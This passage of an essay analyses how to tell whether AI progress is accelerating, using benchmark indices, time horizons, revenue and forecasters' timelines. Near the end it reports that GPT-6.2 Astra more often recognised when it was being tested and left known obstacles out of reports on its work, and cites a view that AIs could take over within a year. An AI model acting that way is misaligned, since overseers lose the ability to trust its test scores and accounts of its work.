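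Naam's data are therefore good evidence that a 30- or 40-hour horizon should not be read as 30 or 40 hours of a researcher's work. They are also a reason for caution about using agents where a failure rate above 20% is unacceptable. They are weaker evidence about the pace of progress, and at 50% success they fit fairly steady exponential growth.

A commenter on Todd's essay also doubts that the horizon can be extrapolated, because long projects may need different skills, not just more of the same ones. A junior developer who can build a major feature in a few weeks isn't necessarily ready to lead a million-line project for years. Likewise, a model that can plan and correct itself over several weeks may not soon manage several months, though some forecasters expect it to. Real-world progress could then slow on projects beyond a certain length, even while short tasks keep getting easier.

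### From more code to more software

Even if a model with higher benchmark scores speeds up an individual's work, the product may not be finished sooner. Faster coding doesn't by itself speed up the design, review and testing that a software release also needs.

Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast but leaves everything else unchanged. Releases would then rise by 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%.

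Flat software output would therefore be poor evidence that model capabilities have saturated. Models could keep getting better at coding for years while the number of releases stayed flat because developers were waiting for code reviews. More releases might not benefit users either, since the extra ones may be minor updates or users may have no time for more software.

OpenAI has seen some effects besides increased code output. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of its main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding advice sessions because attendance had fallen. Both changes fit the high success rate for technical questions. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the supply of computing power had also grown, so agents can't be the only cause. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on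 the work that is hardest to automate.

### What customers pay

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Customers who pay more for AI are probably getting more out of it, and they judge it on their own work, which includes the missing context and difficult colleagues that test designers leave out.

The frontier companies' combined revenue grew at an increasing rate between 2024 and early 2026, but Anthropic's rising share could explain that by itself. If company A grew 3.5-fold every year and company B grew tenfold, roughly as OpenAI and Anthropic did, their combined growth rate would rise as B's share increased, even though each company's own rate stayed constant.

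| Year | Company A | Company B | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 | |
| 1 | 350 | 100 | 450 | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | 1,225 | 1,000 | 2,225 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 4,288 | 10,000 | 14,288 | 6.4-fold |

If Anthropic keeps growing tenfold a year once it has most of the market and few customers left to take from OpenAI, spending on AI has accelerated. If its growth instead slows to OpenAI's rate, the apparent acceleration was a shift in market share.

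Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted that this pace could last, because there wasn't enough computing power to serve that many customers. A chip shortage can therefore slow revenue growth even while models keep improving and demand keeps growing.

Revenue can also grow when models don't improve, because companies take months to test a product, approve it and train their staff. And price is a poor measure of value when competition is strong. Todd estimates that coding agents could do an hour-long programming task for about $0.30, while a person would charge $30, so a customer could save $29.70 and add only $0.30 to the developer's revenue.

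Chip rental prices are a second market signal. They had been falling by around 30% a year as each generation of chips became more efficient, but they rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. He would expect something like this if AI workers were becoming more valuable faster than companies could install chips to run them. He also thought the rise might be temporary, caused by the sudden popularity of Anthropic's coding tools.

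## What each view predicts, and how soon the data could decide

GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI score in September 2026, at 166, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that pace, the best model of September 2027 will score about 180. At 6 points a year, the pace of non-reasoning models, it will score 172, and at twice the current pace it will score 194.

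Two of the paths below are not straight lines. In the level shift, the frontier gains its usual 14 points a year plus an extra 6 points within six months, about the size of the jump with o1-mini. In the continuing acceleration, the pace starts at 14 points a year and doubles every year, so the total gain after *t* years is 14(2^t − 1)/ln 2.

| Path | March 2027 | September 2027 | September 2028 |
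|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown to 6 points a year | 169 | 172 | 178 |
| Steady 14 points a year | 173 | 180 | 194 |
| Level shift of 6 points | 179 | 186 | 200 |
| Pace doubles once, to 28 | 180 | 194 | 222 |
| Continuing acceleration | 174 | 186 | 227 |

In March 2027, the level shift looks just like a lasting doubling of the pace. By September, it looks just like continuing acceleration instead, because both paths reach 186. The difference between those two is obvious only in 2028, when the level shift is at 200 and continuing acceleration is at 227.

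The same exercise works for the time horizon, which Kinniment and colleagues found doubles about every 3.6 months. Suppose the best models can now complete tasks of one working week, close to Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours. A year later, the horizon would be ten weeks at the current pace and less than three weeks if the pace slowed as much as in the first row of the table. It would be about half a year under either the level shift or the continuing acceleration, and about two years under a lasting doubling of the pace.

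These gaps look easier to detect than a few index points, but the errors are larger too. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which implies a standard error of more than three months of progress, compared with less than two months on the ECI. METR's new suite has longer tasks and should give more precise estimates, but someone still has to estimate human completion times for tasks that take as long as six months.

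### How long the paths take to separate

The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, extends about 3.2 points either side of its score. A 90% interval covers 1.645 standard errors in each direction, so the standard error is about 2 points. If two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. By the usual standard of two standard errors, a gap has to reach about 5.7 points before it counts as real. If the pace changes by Δ points a year, the frontier will on average be that far from its old trend after *T* years:

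*T* = 5.7/Δ

| New pace, points a year | Change from 14 | Expected gap reaches 5.7 points | 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 14 | 5 months | 7 months |
| 6 | 8 | 8 to 9 months | 12 months |
| 21 | 7 | 10 months | 14 months |
| 16 | 2 | Nearly 3 years | 4 years |

The table includes the last column because, on the date in the third column, random error hides the change about half the time. All the times assume that the old pace was exactly 14, so they are slightly optimistic.

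If the pace doubled when Astra came out, it would probably show by spring 2027. A rise from 14 to 16 points a year might not show until 2029 or 2030, although it would add an extra 10 points over five years.

More frequent releases would mainly help detect small changes sooner. With eight new records a year, and if their errors were independent, a fitted line would show a rise from 14 to 16 after about twenty months instead of nearly three years. The time needed to detect a doubling would hardly change, because only three or four records would arrive in that time.

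Correlated errors can shorten or lengthen the wait. If the same faulty questions lowered two models' scores on the same tests, much of the error would cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 2.8 points to 2, and the times in the third column shrink by almost a third.

Errors in the scale itself are worse, because more releases would not reveal them. If Epoch has misjudged how its newest tests relate to the older ones, so that distances above 160 are stretched by 10%, a true pace of 14 would appear as 15.4. A small acceleration might therefore never be detectable on this index, but a 10% error could not be mistaken for a doubling of the pace.

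Identifying the kind of acceleration takes longer than detecting acceleration. On the paths above, a lasting doubling would be 5.7 points ahead of the level shift after ten months. Continuing acceleration would take about sixteen months, until the end of 2027, to reach the same lead. Some forecasters expect AI to have automated most AI research by then, which makes waiting for the index a poor plan.

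### What else to watch

Other observations could give an earlier answer, or at least show why the index is moving as it is.

| Observation | Saturation | Steady rate | Level shift | Continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI gain per year | 6 points or fewer | About 14 | About 20 once, then 14 | About 20, then 40 |
| Each company's gain | The leaders all slow together | Companies speed up and slow down at different times | Each company jumps once, then resumes its old pace | The leaders keep getting faster, including OpenAI |
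| Fresh tests that models still fail | Scores stall well below the maximum | The odds of success grow by a constant factor | A burst on several tests, then a constant factor | The factor keeps growing |
| Tasks no program can check | Experts see no improvement | Slow but regular improvement | One clear step | Improvement becomes as fast as in programming |
| Anthropic's internal models, AECI gain per year | Below 15 points | 24 to 29 | Back to about 15 | More than 40 |
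| Points gained per tenfold rise in training compute | Falls | Stays constant | Rises briefly | Rises with each generation |

Data on Anthropic's internal models could decide the question soonest. METR found that the company's index had risen about 29 points in a year, or about 24 if part of that was a one-off jump at Mythos. If the pace doubles again over the course of the coming year, the index will rise by about 42 points, compared with 29 at a steady pace. If Anthropic's scores are about as precise as Epoch's, the difference should be detectable after eight months, around June 2027. Outsiders will see it only if Anthropic publishes the scores.

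The compute row can show changes that don't appear in the first row. If the ECI kept rising 14 points a year while training compute grew more slowly, methods would be improving faster than before. If compute had to grow faster to maintain the 14 points, returns would be diminishing even though the ECI trend hadn't slowed. The leading developers don't publish enough for outsiders to check this directly, but outsiders can make a rough comparison using compute estimates for open-weight models.

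If the companies agreed to slow down, the top two rows would also look like saturation, and a pause in training would flatten the internal scores too. But the gain per unit of compute would not necessarily fall, because the companies would be choosing to use less compute.

The row on unchecked tasks has the least data. Newsroom America reported that in November METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If they started using such evaluations in their own work, that would clearly show that the models' judgement had improved, but a single success would not show how often the models succeed.

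### Reading a release on launch day

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, GPT-6 Astra's record was 75 days old. In that time, the frontier would have gained 1.2 points at the slow pace, 2.9 at the steady pace and 5.8 at the doubled pace, so a model at the frontier would score about 167, 169 or 172. The highest and lowest predictions are less than 5.7 points apart, so no single score could have shown which pace was right.

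The developer's announcement usually comes first. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost per task.

But Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had been used. If Fable scored 60% on the 113, its score on all 122 could be between 56% and 63%. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, Astra at "xhigh" and Fable at its maximum, which makes the cost comparison especially hard to interpret.

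Measuring progress means comparing a model with its predecessor rather than with a rival. OpenAI reports gains of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam and 6.2 on GDPval v2, its own test of longer projects in fields such as consulting and finance, but it chose which tests to report.

An independent score was available the same day. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of about 62, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in September but about 57 on the November scale, presumably because Artificial Analysis had revised its tests again. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the September figure would overstate the gain as 9 points.

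Those 5 points can't simply be added to the ECI, either. When GPT-6 Astra came out, its score on this index was about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's, although their ECI scores differed by four or five points. GPT-6.2 Astra also didn't raise the frontier on this index, because Fable 5.2 had reached 65 eight days earlier.

Fable's launch shows why it is best to choose the tests in advance. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1 from 56.3% to 69.9% on the programming test FrontierSWE v2, and from 27.6% to 64.9% on RoboDojo, a simulated robotics test. The odds of success rose 1.8-fold on the first and almost fivefold on the second, so one release can support very different conclusions about the pace of progress, depending on the test chosen. The feats described in launch posts are even harder to use as evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*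 (2026) describes the models formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. This impressive result can help measure the rate of progress only if Anthropic also gave the task to earlier models.

The safety documents are also worth checking. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Crossing a threshold shows how capable the model is, but it doesn't show whether models are improving faster. The model's scores also deserve a little less trust because it showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

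One new score should change a reader's mind only slightly. Suppose Epoch eventually gives GPT-6.2 Astra an ECI of 171, two points above the steady trend. With a standard error of 2.8, that score is about 1.3 times as likely if the pace has doubled as if it hasn't. A reader who had thought the two equally likely should then put the chance of a doubling at 56%. A score of 169 should instead lower it from 50% to 38%.

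### What forecasters concluded in November

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" sometime in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They roughly define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

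They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research work | Late 2027 |
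| Extending self-reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The second method doesn't assume any further acceleration. Continuing acceleration would bring the date forward, but the forecast of 2027 can hold without it if the recent pace is as fast as METR thinks. Showing that the trend is now a straight line is therefore not enough to refute the forecast. A sceptic has to dispute METR's estimate of the pace or argue that a superhuman researcher is further away than the forecasters assume.

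The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on Anthropic's data or METR's analysis of it. A mistake there would shift several of the dates together.

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. They then looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusions. Such a surprising result is also a reason to suspect the measurement, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3 times.

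Zvi reacted less strongly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

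### How their earlier forecasts fared

On most of the measures that could be checked, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace when each category counted equally. Counting each prediction equally instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84% in February. In July, after more data had come in, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

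Yet by November, the same group thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be right, because the first covers a broad set of predictions and the second covers only how much AI speeds up AI research. The second relies on one company's data and is much less certain.

The group's dates have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly, before the big change in November.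 Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but dates that move by years within twelve months should have wide error bars.

Some other forecasts for 2026 were too slow. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. By March, she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from there, it will reach about 97 hours by the end of the year. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, it would reach about 43 hours at the same rate. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

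Naam thinks the fast forecasts are still badly wrong, based on OpenAI's figures on real work. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The AI Futures Project relies heavily on Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different companies. If Anthropic published success rates on its own researchers' tasks, by month and task length, both sides could compare the same kind of evidence without waiting for another year of ECI scores.
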